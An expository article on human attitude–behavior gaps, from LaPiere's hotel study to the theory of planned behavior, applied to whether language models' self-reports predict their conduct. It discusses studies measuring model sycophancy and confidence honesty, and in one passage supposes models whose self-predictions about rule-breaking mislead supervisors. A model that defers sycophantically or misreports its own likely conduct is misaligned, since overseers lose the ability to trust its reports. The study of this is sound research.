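# Attitude–behavior gaps in people and what they teach about language models' self-reports

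## LaPiere's hotel study and the meaning of an attitude–behavior gap

An attitude–behavior gap is a difference between what people say about themselves and what they do. Someone may say recycling is important but throw bottles in the trash, or say they will vote and then stay home on election day. Social psychologists define an attitude as a lasting favorable or unfavorable evaluation of a thing, group or act, and they usually measure it by questionnaire. A self-report is any answer that describes the respondent's own attitudes, values, preferences, intentions or likely acts. The criterion is the measured behavior that the self-report is supposed to predict.

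Psychologists and sociologists have studied the attitude–behavior gap since the 1930s, and their work is now also useful for studying language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models answer questions about themselves as fluently as people do. A researcher can ask a model whether it would deceive a user, or which of two values it puts first, and asking takes far less effort than observing the model in thousands of situations. The researcher still needs to know whether the answers predict what the model does. Psychologists and sociologists have long asked the same question about people, and have worked on explaining why people's answers differ from their actions.

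### The journey and the letter

Richard LaPiere, a sociologist at Stanford University, distrusted questionnaires before he ran his famous study. For work published in 1928, he asked people in France and England, in everyday conversation, whether they would admit guests who were not white, and then looked at the policies of hotels in both countries. The answers agreed with the policies. The English gave less welcoming answers, and more English hotels excluded such guests. But as the lecture slides *Attitudes and Behaviour* point out, a hotel's policy is still a verbal response, so LaPiere had only compared one kind of verbal response with another.

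LaPiere's next study compared what people said with what they did. Between 1930 and 1932 he traveled widely across the United States with a young Chinese couple, when the law restricted Chinese immigration and barred Chinese residents from owning land. The three stopped at 251 establishments: 67 places to sleep (hotels, tourist homes and auto-camps, which were roadside sites for motorists) and 184 restaurants and cafés. Only one, which he called a "rather inferior auto-camp", turned them away. He judged that the staff at 72 of the restaurants and cafés treated them with more than ordinary consideration.

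About six months after each visit, LaPiere mailed the establishment a questionnaire that asked, "Will you accept members of the Chinese race as guests in your establishment?" He got 128 replies, from about half of the places. Of these, 118 said no, nine were unsure or said it would depend, and one said yes. So 92 percent of the establishments that replied said they would refuse Chinese guests, though all of them, with at most one exception, had already served Chinese guests.

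Some later accounts reverse the order and say that LaPiere wrote to the establishments before visiting them. He wrote afterward, so no owner had a written refusal to live up to or be embarrassed by when the couple walked in. But the visit might have influenced the reply, so LaPiere also sent the same question to establishments that the three had never entered. He again received 128 replies, of which 113 were no, 14 were unsure and one was yes. The refusal rate was 88 percent, compared with 92 percent among the places they had visited, so the visits are very unlikely to have caused the refusals.

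### What the design leaves open

The most damaging objection is that a waiter or desk clerk received the couple, while an owner or manager may well have answered the mail, so nobody need have contradicted himself. The psychologist Ronald Dillehay pressed this point in 1973, and Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, record it among the early defenses of the attitude concept. LaPiere's figures don't show how often this happened. They do show a gap between what establishments said they would do and what they did, but that gap may not have existed within any one person.

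The letter's wording, "members of the Chinese race," probably also called up a stereotype, but the actual guests were charming and well dressed, spoke English without an accent and were, in LaPiere's phrase, "skillful smilers." In 1970, Icek Ajzen and co-workers wrote that a fair question would have had to mention a young, self-confident, well-to-do couple in the company of an educated white gentleman. Ajzen and Martin Fishbein later generalized this criticism into the compatibility principle, the rule that an attitude predicts behavior best when researchers measure both at the same level of generality.

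That white gentleman was LaPiere himself, and his presence may have made staff more willing to serve the couple. He seems to have foreseen this objection. According to *Attitudes and Behaviour*, staff served the couple 31 times while he was absent. This is about one visit in eight, so it only partly answers the objection.

The other half of the establishments did not reply, but this weakens the finding less than one might expect. Even if all of them would have answered yes, at least 117 businesses, close to half of those on the route, served the couple and then wrote that they would not.

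A further explanation accepts LaPiere's findings but attributes the gap to politeness. Turning away two smiling people at a counter is awkward, and people feel much more pressure to be polite then than when they fill in a form. Howerton, Meltzer and Olson (2012), whose study Ajzen and colleagues describe as a replication, compared how bed-and-breakfast owners responded to emails and phone calls requesting rooms for a honeymoon. Owners declined or ignored emails from men with male partners more often than emails from men with female partners, though the researchers found no such difference for women. On the phone, a different sample of owners accepted every request, whatever the caller's apparent sexual orientation. These results fit the politeness explanation well, but the parallel with LaPiere is weaker than it looks, because an emailed booking request is a real request and an owner who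 ignores it has already discriminated. The study compared conduct in an impersonal medium with conduct in a personal one, and did not ask owners to describe themselves.

Firmin (2010), in *The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere’s Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study*, says that nobody could replicate LaPiere's study today, but credits it with bringing field studies of real incidents into social psychology.

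### What LaPiere was attacking

Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that LaPiere was criticizing questionnaires, and that textbooks often misread his study as proof that attitudes do not guide behavior. On their account, LaPiere took a person's true attitude to be the tendency to act in a certain way, and he found a discrepancy between that tendency and what a questionnaire measures. LaPiere's 1934 paper supports this reading. In it he defines a social attitude as a pattern of behavior in response to particular social situations, and he objects that a questionnaire obtains only "a verbal reaction to an entirely symbolic situation." LaPiere thought such a reaction might match what the respondent would do in the real situation, but that nothing guaranteed it. In 1969 he was still complaining that his study had done nothing to discourage paper-and-pencil tests.

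Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, goes further in the same direction. He argues that it is nonsense to worry that attitudes fail to relate to behavior, because observers can infer attitudes only from behavior, and answering a question is also behavior. This is a fair point about the word "attitude", but it doesn't solve the practical problem. A traveler who had relied on those 118 letters would have been wrong about almost every establishment on the route.

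Most psychologists since have kept "attitude" for the evaluation and treated its link to behavior as a question for research. By that definition, LaPiere measured intentions rather than attitudes, because his letter asked owners what they would do, not whether they liked or disliked Chinese guests. Ajzen and colleagues use the term "literal inconsistency" for cases where people don't do what they said they would or, as here, do what they said they would not. They contrast it with "evaluative inconsistency", where a general attitude toward some object, such as a religious group or a labor union, fails to predict a particular act toward it. Most of the research that followed LaPiere looked for evaluative inconsistency, but people have often lumped the results together with his.

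### Wicker's review and the size of a correlation

In the second study of this kind, in 1937, Stephen Corey measured college students' attitudes toward cheating at the start of a semester, then gave them chances to cheat by letting them score several of their own tests. Unlike LaPiere, he expected the attitudes to predict the cheating, but the correlation was close to zero.

By the late 1960s, at least 45 studies had measured attitudes by questionnaire and then observed behavior. Researchers had tried to predict absenteeism from job satisfaction, attendance at union meetings from attitudes toward unions, and white students' willingness to pose for a photograph with a Black person from their racial attitudes. Allan Wicker reviewed this work in 1969 and reported that correlations between attitudes and acts were "rarely above .30" and often "near zero." He saw little evidence that people have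 stable attitudes that shape both what they say and what they do.

A correlation, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two sets of measurements follow each other. Take a group of people, each with an attitude score x and a behavior score y. For each person, work out how far x lies above or below the group's average x, do the same for y, and multiply the two distances. The product is positive when the person is above average on both or below average on both, and negative otherwise. Adding up the products and dividing by a term for the overall spread of the scores gives

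r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. If behavior rises in exact step with attitude, r is 1. If knowing one gives no help in a straight-line guess at the other, r is 0. The square of r is the share of variance explained, meaning the fraction of the differences in behavior that such a guess from the attitude scores accounts for.

Wicker's correlation of .30 accounts for only 9 percent of the variance, but it looks more substantial when expressed as a difference between groups. If half of a group holds a favorable attitude and half of the group performs the act, a correlation of .30 means that 65 percent of those with a favorable attitude perform it, compared with 35 percent of the others. That difference would help a campaign decide whom to telephone, but it would not let a researcher reliably predict what one particular person will do. In the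 many studies where r was near zero, the two percentages would be nearly the same.

Wicker's review was a serious blow to social psychologists. Gordon Allport had only recently called attitude the most distinctive and indispensable concept in American social psychology, and the discipline was already in a crisis of confidence. Sociologists, who had long put more weight on norms and social context, were less surprised. Some psychologists disputed the sample. Herbert Kelman objected in 1974 that Wicker had concentrated on experiments and neglected surveys, where attitudes and behavior agreed much better. Still, psychologists could easily blame each earlier failure on its own faulty method, but 45 failures together were harder to explain that way.

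One explanation was that respondents had shaded their answers to look good, which is called social desirability bias. Researchers could get around this by disguising a questionnaire's purpose or by recording reactions that people barely control, such as sweating palms and pupil width. If shading had caused the low correlations, these measures should have predicted behavior better than plain questions. Few researchers checked, and Ajzen and colleagues report that in the few studies that did, the plain questions predicted behavior better. Several of the disguised tests were too unreliable to be useful, and many of the bodily measures seemed to register arousal of any kind. So there is little evidence that insincerity explains Wicker's low correlations, though such flawed measures are a poor way to rule it out.

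### Two ways for a self-report to be wrong

LaPiere's and Corey's results are different failures, though they look alike and people tell them as one story. The invented figures below illustrate the difference. Anna does each of the five acts on the same share of occasions as Ben, and they differ only in what they say about themselves.

| Act | How often both do it | How often Anna says she does | How often Ben says he does |
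|---|---|---|---|
| Gives to a street collector | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Corrects a bill that is too low | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Admits a mistake unprompted | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Lets another driver merge | 40% | 70% | 10% |
| Returns a borrowed book on time | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Average | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Correlation with actual rates | | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Anna rates herself 30 points too high on every line, so her answers contain a level error, meaning that they are too high on average. She still knows which acts she does more often, and the correlation between her answers and her conduct is exactly 1. Ben's average is exactly right, so he has no level error, but he has an ordering error because his answers carry no information about which acts he does more often.

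A correlation cannot reveal Anna's mistake, because the formula uses only distances from the average, and adding 30 to every answer also raises the average by 30. Ben's overestimates and underestimates cancel, so comparing averages cannot reveal his mistake. Anyone who learns how much Anna exaggerates can correct her answers by subtracting that amount. This would not work for Ben, because some of his answers are too high and others are too low.

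LaPiere found a large level error, with fewer than 1 percent of the replies promising acceptance and more than 99 percent of the visits meeting with it. His data can show almost nothing about ordering, that is, whether the less welcoming letters came from the less welcoming places, because only one of the 251 places, an auto-camp, had refused the couple. *Attitudes and Behaviour* gives the number of questionnaires mailed as 250, one short of the total. If the missing one is the auto-camp, then every reply came from a business that had served the couple, and r is undefined because behavior did not vary. Suppose instead that the auto-camp replied and said no, and that the only yes came from a place that had served them. If the unsure replies are counted as refusals, the correlation is 1/127, or about .008, even though no establishment that promised more did less. A tiny correlation is therefore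 close to meaningless when nearly everyone behaves the same way.

Corey's study and most of the studies in Wicker's review tested whether differences in people's attitudes predicted differences in their behavior. Corey, for example, tested whether students with stricter views on cheating cheated less than students with laxer ones. Even with no such correlation, the students could have described themselves accurately as a group.

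### Asking a language model about itself

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, then trained further to respond as a helpful assistant. To get a self-report, a researcher writes a question into the prompt, the text that the model receives. The question may be an item from a human personality test with a scale from 1 to 5, a choice between two values, or a request to predict how often the model would refuse in a given kind of case. The researcher records the written answer or, where the developer gives access to it, the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer. Models' answers are usually partly random, so careful researchers ask the same question many times. They also vary its wording and the order of the options, in case these affect the answer.

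Measuring the criterion is harder. The easiest method is to describe an invented situation and ask the model to choose. Researchers can also give the model a real piece of work, such as advising a customer or summarizing a document, and have people or a second model grade the result for the trait. Or they can let the model use files, email and a command line in a test environment and log each step it takes.

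Invented situations deserve some suspicion for the same reason LaPiere objected to questionnaires. A model that chooses an option in a story has given a verbal reaction to a symbolic situation. A study that finds a match between a model's stated values and its choices in such stories may therefore have compared one kind of statement with another, as LaPiere did in France and England. Although everything a language model produces is text (or something close to it), writing "I would not delete the file" still differs from issuing the command that deletes it, because the command affects something outside the conversation, even if that something is only a test machine.

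Some of the old objections are easier to address with a model. A researcher can eliminate the six-month delay between visit and letter and describe the exact situation in the question, including the well-dressed couple. Dillehay's question about whether the same person answered the letter and stood at the desk still applies in a different form, because the same model can answer under one set of standing instructions and act under another, and a developer may change the model behind a product name between the two measurements. Order also matters, because a model can read its earlier output within a session (one conversation). If the question comes first, the later act may follow from the earlier answer, and if the act comes first, the model can base its self-description on the record of what it did. Using separate sessions avoids this, provided the software does not carry memories between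 them.

### What a correlation runs across

In research on people, correlations are usually computed across persons, with each person contributing one attitude score and one behavior score. Reports seldom discuss this choice, but it changes the result. In a 1983 study, Davidson and Morrison followed 221 married women for a year and compared the contraceptive method each woman intended to use with the one she used. According to the systematic review *Toward person-centred measures of contraceptive demand*, they computed the agreement in two ways. They tested across women whether those who intended to use condoms, for example, were the ones who ended up using them, and within women whether each woman used the method she preferred to her own alternatives.

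| Method | Across women | Within women |
|---|---|---|
| Condoms | .63 | .86 |
| Pill | .77 | .83 |
| IUD | .85 | .94 |
| Diaphragm | .78 | .92 |

The figures are phi coefficients, which are correlations for yes-or-no measurements. For condoms, the share of variance explained rises from 40 percent to 74 percent with no change in the women or in what they did. A likely reason is that a woman chooses among methods, so what counts is how condoms stand against her other options, and a comparison between women leaves those out. (The criterion here was the women's own account of what they had used, so even these high figures compare two self-reports.)

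Researchers have not settled on one way to measure the gap in language models. A study may score a dozen models on self-reported caution and on how cautiously they behave, then correlate the two scores across models. The result would help a buyer who wants to pick the most cautious model from its self-description. But a dozen models is a small sample, and models from the same developer resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent models would. With only five models, even a correlation of .80 falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, which is about .88.

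A correlation across situations measures how well a model predicts where it will go wrong, which matters to someone who has already chosen that model. A high correlation across models doesn't guarantee that any of them can do this. Suppose three models predict that they will break a certain rule in 10, 20 and 30 percent of tasks, and they do break it at exactly those rates. The correlation across models is perfect. But each model might predict that it will break the rule when writing code and actually break it when handling email, so a supervisor who relied on its predictions would watch the wrong tasks.

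Other studies keep one model and vary its instructions, telling it to be a daring investor in one run and a timid one in another, and then correlate self-description with conduct across these settings. A high correlation means that instructions change self-description and conduct together. But the instruction may be producing both, so the correlation reveals little about whether the model describes itself accurately when it hasn't been assigned a role. A study may also correlate across values, by having a model rank honesty, loyalty, fairness and so on, and then counting how often each one wins when they conflict in the model's choices. A model could rank every value correctly and still be far off about how often it acts on any of them, which is the same mistake Anna made.

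## Why general attitudes predict single acts poorly

In one study from Wicker's 1969 review, researchers measured white participants' attitudes toward Black Americans. Each participant then watched a Black or white stranger, who was secretly working with the researchers, sign or refuse to sign a petition for longer library hours. The participants' attitudes barely predicted whether they signed the petition themselves. This is unsurprising, since anyone who wants the library open late has a reason to sign, whatever they think of the person who went first.

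Much of the research Wicker reviewed had the same weakness. As Ajzen and colleagues point out, researchers measured a broad attitude toward a group or institution, then picked one easily observed act and assumed it represented all of people's behavior toward that group or institution.

### Matching the question to the act

Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, proposed describing every act by its action, target, context and time. Someone might enroll (action) in a continuing education course (target) at the local community college (context) the next time the college offers it (time). An attitude question has the same four elements but can leave some of them open. Asking how much someone likes the church, for example, specifies only a target. According to the compatibility principle, which they first called correspondence, an attitude predicts an act best when the question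 and the measure of behavior have the same four elements, each defined equally broadly or narrowly.

LaPiere's letter and his visits matched on only one of the four:

| Element | In the letter | During the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Accepting as guests | Giving a room or a meal |
| Target | "Members of the Chinese race" | One well-dressed young couple, usually with a white companion |
| Context | Not stated | Face to face, with the guests already inside |
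| Time | Not stated | Right away |

Ajzen and Fishbein reviewed the published research and judged how closely each attitude measure matched the behavior it was supposed to predict. They found strong relations between attitude and behavior only where at least the target and the action matched. Across studies, the degree of match correlated at .83 with the strength of the relation, so it accounts for about 69 percent of the variation in how well attitudes predicted behavior.

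That figure calls for caution because rating a match takes judgment, and researchers who write well-matched questions may also run more careful studies. Kraus avoided the second problem in a 1995 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, by examining eight studies that varied the match and held everything else constant. In these, attitudes toward the act itself correlated .54 with behavior and explained 29 percent of the variance, while general attitudes correlated .13 and explained less than 2 percent.

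Prejudice researchers still mostly compare broad attitudes with single acts, and still find low correlations. Oswald and colleagues pooled this research in 2013 and found that ordinary questionnaires about racial and ethnic attitudes correlated .19 with behavior. The implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how fast people sort words and pictures, did no better, at .14. Disguised tests also predicted behavior poorly in Wicker's day. Ajzen and colleagues attribute the low correlations to the mismatch between a general attitude and a specific act.

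### What a general attitude leaves out

Louis Thurstone, who developed one of the first attitude scales, had seen the difficulty in 1931. He wrote that two people could feel equally favorable toward something and still act on the feeling in quite different ways. One churchgoer gives money, for example, and another organizes the church picnic. A researcher who records only donations will conclude that the second person's attitude and behavior disagree. (One remedy is to record many acts and add them up.)

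A single act also has many causes that have nothing to do with the general attitude. Suppose that ten independent causes, all equally strong, determine how much a person puts in the collection plate this Sunday. One is the person's attitude toward the church. The others include how much cash they are carrying, who is sitting next to them and what they gave last week. If a question measures m of n such causes perfectly, it explains m/n of the variance, and its correlation with the act is

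r = √(m/n).

A question about the church in general measures one of the ten causes, so r = √(1/10), or about .32. This is close to the .30 that Wicker's correlations rarely exceeded, even though the imaginary questionnaire contains no errors and nobody lied. A question about giving to this Sunday's collection also prompts the person to consider their cash, their neighbor and last week's gift. If the answer reflects four of the ten causes, r rises to √(4/10), or about .63.

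Studies find a similar pattern, although real causes are neither equal nor independent. In a 1969 study, Ostrom used attitudes toward the church to predict attendance, donations and time spent in meditation, and the median correlation was .19. In 1971, Kothandapani asked people about the act he wanted to predict, using birth control, and the median correlation was .68. The two studies differ in more than how closely the attitude matched the act, so this comparison is weaker evidence than Kraus's eight studies.

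The best-known demonstration also concerns contraception. Davidson and Jaccard (1979), in *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation*, followed women over two years and asked about their attitudes at several levels of generality. According to Macmillan's *Predicting Behavior*, a textbook summary of the result, the women's use of the pill was unrelated to their general attitudes toward birth control but correlated with their attitudes toward the pill and toward taking it. A woman can strongly favor birth control and use a diaphragm, so her general attitude is weak evidence of which method she will choose. Asking about the pill specifies the target, asking about taking it adds the action, and asking about taking it during the next two years would also match the period of the study.

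Davidson and Jaccard also expected attitudes to predict behavior less well when more time passed before the act, when the attitude changed in the meantime, and when the person had to complete a series of steps first. For a woman starting the pill, those steps would include getting a prescription.

*Population psychology*, an earlier survey of 270 married women in the American Midwest, showed the same pattern for intentions to have a two-child family, to have a child within two years and to use the pill. The less closely the attitude question matched the intention question in specificity, the lower the correlation between them.

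Even an intention can be too general to predict a specific act well. Managers on an exercise program stated how firmly they intended to exercise over the next 12 months, and researchers tracked how often they did one prescribed exercise, such as climbing stairs, over five months. The correlation was only .21. The format of the answer matters too. In 1994, Courneya and McAuley asked people how likely they were to be physically active over the next four weeks and how many times they intended to be. The likelihood ratings correlated .44 with the number of times people later reported being active, and the intended number of times correlated .60.

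### From attitude to intention to act

Ajzen and Fishbein also developed the theory of reasoned action to explain where specific intentions come from, and Ajzen later extended it into the theory of planned behavior. Researchers have used the two theories in very many studies of people, and some have since given the associated questionnaire to language models.

In the theory of planned behavior, the immediate cause of an act is the intention to do it. That intention depends on the person's attitude toward the act, the social pressure they perceive (the subjective norm), and how far they believe they are able to do it (perceived control). Each of these depends on more specific beliefs.

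For the attitude, the theory gives a formula:

A = Σ bᵢeᵢ,

where bᵢ is how likely the person thinks consequence i is, and eᵢ is how good or bad they would find it. Suppose a woman thinks the pill is very likely to prevent pregnancy (b = 3), which she wants (e = +3), and fairly likely to cause side effects (b = 2), which she would dislike (e = −2). Her attitude toward taking it is 9 − 4 = +5. Social pressure works the same way, except that the researcher multiplies what each important person wants her to do by how much she cares about complying. If her husband is in favor (+2) and she cares a lot about his view (3), while her mother is strongly against (−3) and she cares little (1), the total is 6 − 3 = +3. The intention is then a weighted sum of attitude A, social pressure N and perceived control C:

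I = w₁A + w₂N + w₃C.

The weights, which researchers estimate from data, differ between acts and between groups of people. In one early test, Ajzen and Fishbein had people play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Players' intentions to cooperate depended mostly on social pressure when the instructions encouraged cooperation, and mostly on their own attitudes when the instructions encouraged competition.

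The formulas predict intentions fairly well. In the Midwestern survey, beliefs about consequences and about other people's wishes explained an average of 60 percent of the variance in intentions. In larger meta-analyses, the multiple correlation (the correlation between intention and the best weighted sum of its predictors) was .63 to .71, so the predictors explained 40 to 50 percent of the variance. Attitude is usually the strongest of the three predictors, with average correlations with intention of .45 to .60, compared with .34 to .42 for social pressure and .35 to .46 for perceived control.

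Perceived control also helps predict behavior, because people can't carry out an intention if the act is beyond them. Nobody has a good way to measure actual control, so researchers use people's beliefs about it instead. On average, these beliefs add only about 2 percent to the variance explained in behavior, but the figure varies widely. They added 1 percent among people attending an exercise class, who mostly felt in control, and 12 percent among smokers, who mostly did not feel in control of their smoking.

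Most of this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove that beliefs cause intentions or that intentions cause acts. A few experiments do support these causal links. In 1990, Brubaker and Fowler played college men a taped message, based on the theory, that encouraged them to check themselves for testicular cancer. More of these men checked themselves than men who received only information or no message. As expected, the message changed beliefs, which changed attitudes, social pressure and perceived control, and these in turn changed intentions and behavior.

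### How well intentions predict behavior

In a 2001 meta-analysis, Armitage and Conner found an average correlation of .47 between intention and behavior, which means intention explained about 22 percent of the variance in behavior. Other broad meta-analyses range from .45 to .62, and Sheeran got .53 when he pooled meta-analyses in 2002. By comparison, Walter Mischel concluded in 1968 that scores on questionnaires about broad personality traits seldom correlate above about .30 with what people do in a particular situation. A correlation of .30 explains 9 percent of the variance.

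Estimates for attitudes and behavior vary more, partly because the pooled studies mix matched and unmatched questions. Eckes and Six found a correlation of .39 in 1994, and Wallace and colleagues found .36 in 2005. Kim and Hunter reported .47 in 1993, which rose to .79 after they corrected for unreliable questionnaires and for scales that had been cut into two categories. The corrected figure estimates the correlation if both attitude and behavior could be measured without error. Actual questionnaires do contain error, so the uncorrected figure is a better guide to how well they predict behavior.

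Many of the studies that found strong correlations also relied on people's own reports of what they had done. Manstead and co-workers asked pregnant women about breastfeeding and found a correlation of .67 with how the women later said they had fed their babies. Terry and O'Leary asked people about exercising three times a week for a fortnight and found a correlation of .53 with the exercise they later reported. Ajzen and colleagues report that attitudes usually predict self-reported behavior better than behavior that researchers observe. One likely reason is that people who remember their earlier answer, or who want to seem consistent, adjust their second answer to fit. Someone who wants to look athletic may also exaggerate both how much they like exercise and how much of it they did, which creates a correlation even if their actual exercise is unrelated to either answer. Correlations based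 on self-reports therefore probably overstate how well people predict what an observer would see.

### Stable attitudes and direct experience

Wicker doubted that people have stable attitudes at all. Later research supports the weaker claim that only some people's attitudes are stable, and that unstable ones predict very little. Sheeran, Orbell and Trafimow asked students twice, five weeks apart, how much they intended to study over the winter vacation. Among students whose intentions had stayed about the same, intention correlated .58 with how many days a week they later said they had studied, compared with .08 among those whose intentions had shifted.

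The longer the delay before behavior is measured, the more time intentions have to change. In a reanalysis of research on condom use, intentions correlated .60 with behavior a month later but only .12 with behavior a year later. Randall and Wolff found a smaller decline across a wider range of acts, from .65 when less than a day separated the two measurements to .40 when a year or more did. Their decline was statistically significant only in studies that measured behavior objectively, which is another reason to be wary of self-reported behavior.

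People's attitudes toward an activity also predict their behavior better when they have tried it. In a 1977 experiment, Regan and Fazio introduced people to five types of puzzle. Some worked on the puzzles, and others only read descriptions and looked at solved examples. Everyone rated how interesting each type was and then had 15 minutes to play freely. For people who had tried the puzzles, the ratings correlated .51 with the order in which they chose them and .54 with the share of each type they attempted. For the others, the correlations were .22 and .20.

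Direct experience may make an attitude a better predictor of behavior by making it quicker to recall, and so more likely to come to mind when the person acts. Doll and Ajzen tested this explanation in 1992 with video games. Playing the games made attitudes both quicker to recall and more stable, but stability better explained why they predicted behavior more accurately. Glasman and Albarracín's 2006 meta-analysis of attitudes toward unfamiliar things found an average correlation of .51 between attitude and behavior, and also found that direct experience improved prediction by making attitudes more stable.

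Attitudes also predict acts better when people have a personal stake in the issue. Sivacek and Crano asked students about a proposed comprehensive exam that they would have to pass to graduate, then recorded whether they signed a petition against it, volunteered to help the campaign and pledged hours of work. Attitudes correlated with these acts at .24 to .42 among the third of students whom the exam would affect least, and at .60 to .74 among the third whom it would affect most.

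These findings mean that self-reports are poor guides to what people will do when a situation is new to them or they have little reason to care about the subject. Someone who asks people about a situation they have never faced should expect results closer to .22 than to .51.

### Where matched questions fall short

Experiments that change people's intentions and then check their behavior give the clearest evidence on whether intentions cause acts. Webb and Sheeran pooled 47 of these experiments in 2006. The experiments raised intentions by d = 0.66 but changed behavior by only d = 0.36, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. The average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75 percent of untreated people, but did more of the act than about 64 percent of them.

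We should expect behavior to change less than intention. If the two correlate at .53 and the whole relation is causal, a change of 0.66 in intention should change behavior by about 0.66 × 0.53, or 0.35. Webb and Sheeran found almost exactly this. The two figures come from different sets of studies, so the close agreement may be partly luck. But it suggests that the experiments and the correlations are roughly consistent, and that changing people's intentions does change their behavior, though by about half as much.

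General attitudes predict single acts poorly partly because people forget to act. People who failed to act on an intention often say it slipped their minds, and asking people in advance to specify when, where and how they will act makes them much more likely to follow through. Across 94 samples, Gollwitzer and Sheeran found that such plans improved goal achievement by d = 0.65.

Some of the loss is harder to prevent because people answer a questionnaire outside the situation it describes. Army recruits asked in a quiet room may sincerely expect to be brave under fire. Even if the question matches the behavior in target, action, context and time, fear, desire or alcohol may make different considerations matter when the moment comes. Intentions can still help predict behavior in heated situations, though imperfectly. In a study of drug users and sex workers, 72.5 percent of those who intended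 always to use condoms with casual partners or clients said they had done so, compared with 37.5 percent of those without that intention.

Some psychologists also object to the compatibility principle itself, worrying that attitudes toward particular acts are too narrow to have much psychological meaning. A stronger objection is that a fully matched question predicts the act only because it nearly restates it. For example, if a woman says that taking the pill for the next two years would be a good thing for her to do, we learn little from finding that she then takes it.

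Ajzen and colleagues reply that critics have misread the principle as requiring narrow questions, when it requires questions as general as the behavior they are meant to predict. A researcher studying energy conservation as a whole can ask about conservation as a whole, provided the measure of behavior also covers many acts. This answers the worry about narrowness, but a researcher who wants to predict a single act, such as recycling paper every week, still has to ask about that act.

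If the answers were only restatements, they would predict far more accurately. Kraus's matched attitudes left 71 percent of the variance unexplained, and the students with shifting intentions gave answers that were almost useless as predictions, even though they had been asked directly about studying over the vacation. Evaluating an action is also different from forecasting it. Many people think that exercising three times a week would be good for them but have no plans to do it.

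The objection has more force when people have done the act before, because they may just be reporting a habit. In one study of students, the variables in the theory of planned behavior explained 41 percent of the variance in exercise six months later. Adding past exercise raised this to 54 percent, so past behavior carried information that the questionnaire answers did not. But intentions can account for much of the link between past and later behavior when the measure of intention matches the measure of behavior. In Courneya and McAuley's study, past and later activity correlated at .62. Controlling for how likely people thought they were to be active reduced the correlation only to .55, but controlling for how many times they intended to be active reduced it to .34.

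A question that nearly restates the act is fine for someone who only needs a forecast. But they need a separate question for each act, and they have to know in advance which acts to ask about. LaPiere could have described the actual couple in his letter, but only because he already knew who the guests were.

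## Specific and general questions put to language models

Researchers have mostly used the Big Five, the standard framework in personality research, to describe language models' character. It scores openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism from items such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative." Such an item doesn't specify a situation, a listener or a time period, so by the compatibility principle it should predict any single act poorly, whether a person or a language model answers it.

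### Personality scores and task behavior

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether language models' questionnaire scores predict their behavior. They gave 12 chat models the Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, meaning self-control and the pursuit of goals. They then gave them tasks adapted from psychology experiments. These measured risk-taking in a card game, stereotyped associations between words, honesty about how sure the model was of its answers, and sycophancy, meaning giving up its own answer to agree with the user. Each model completed the questionnaires and tasks 27 times, under varying standing instructions and randomness settings.

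Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the direction expected from research on people, about what chance would give. Qwen3 235B did better, with 82 percent of all its links, significant or not, in the expected direction. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o (68 percent) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64 percent) were not clearly above chance.

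Han and colleagues also told models to play an agreeable character. This raised agreeableness scores so much that they strongly predicted which runs had received the instruction, but how often the model deferred to the user barely predicted it.

People would do badly on a similar test, so the models' poor results don't show that their self-reports are worthless. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that correlations between a broad trait and a specific behavior in people rarely exceed about .20, which is 4 percent of the variance. A psychologist who failed to predict how someone played a card game from their openness score would blame the questionnaire first. The original study also asked the questions in one session and set the tasks in another, so no model had access to its earlier answers during the tasks. Either the broad questions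 or the separate sessions might have hidden a real link between self-reports and behavior.

### Asking about the act itself

Kocielnik and colleagues compared general questions about the Big Five personality traits with specific questions based on the theory of planned behavior, which ask about attitude, social pressure, perceived control and intention toward one particular act. They tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several from the Llama and Qwen families. For each of four tasks, the models rated two policies, or ways of doing the task.

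| Task | What the model does | Policies it rates |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | In each of 20 rounds, chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that a loss card wipes out the round's gains | Avoiding losses; seeking gains |
| Sycophancy | Judges 52 moral dilemmas, then judges each again after the user suggests the opposite answer | Independent judgment; deferring when uncertain |
| Honesty | Answers 30 factual questions and rates its confidence, then sees each answer again and gives a new rating | Calibrated confidence; keeping confidence stable |
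| Implicit bias | Assigns words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups | Unbiased sorting; fast, intuitive sorting |

In one intention item for the card game, the model rated from 1 to 7 how far it intended to follow a loss-averse strategy throughout the next 20 rounds. The item specifies the action, target, context and time. The "honesty" task tests only whether a model's stated confidence is accurate and consistent, not whether the model would deceive anyone.

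The researchers ran each model under three standing instructions, three randomness settings and three random seeds, for a total of 27 combinations. With two policies per task, that gave about 54 observations for each model, task and type of question. Each observation pairs how strongly the model endorsed a policy with how closely its behavior followed that policy. The correlation is therefore measured across runs of a single model.

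The table gives the average correlations. The researchers matched two Big Five traits to each task, and the table shows the stronger of the two correlations, with a positive sign if it ran in the direction found in people.

| Task | Matched questions, same session | Matched questions, separate sessions | Big Five, same session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .07 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .06 |
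| Card game | .22 | .12 | .06 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | −.09 |

When the questions and the task shared a session, the matched questions did far better than the Big Five on the first three tasks, averaging .40. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this with the roughly .47 that Armitage and Conner found between intention and behavior in people. The comparison is loose because the human figure was calculated across people and the models' figure across settings of a single program.

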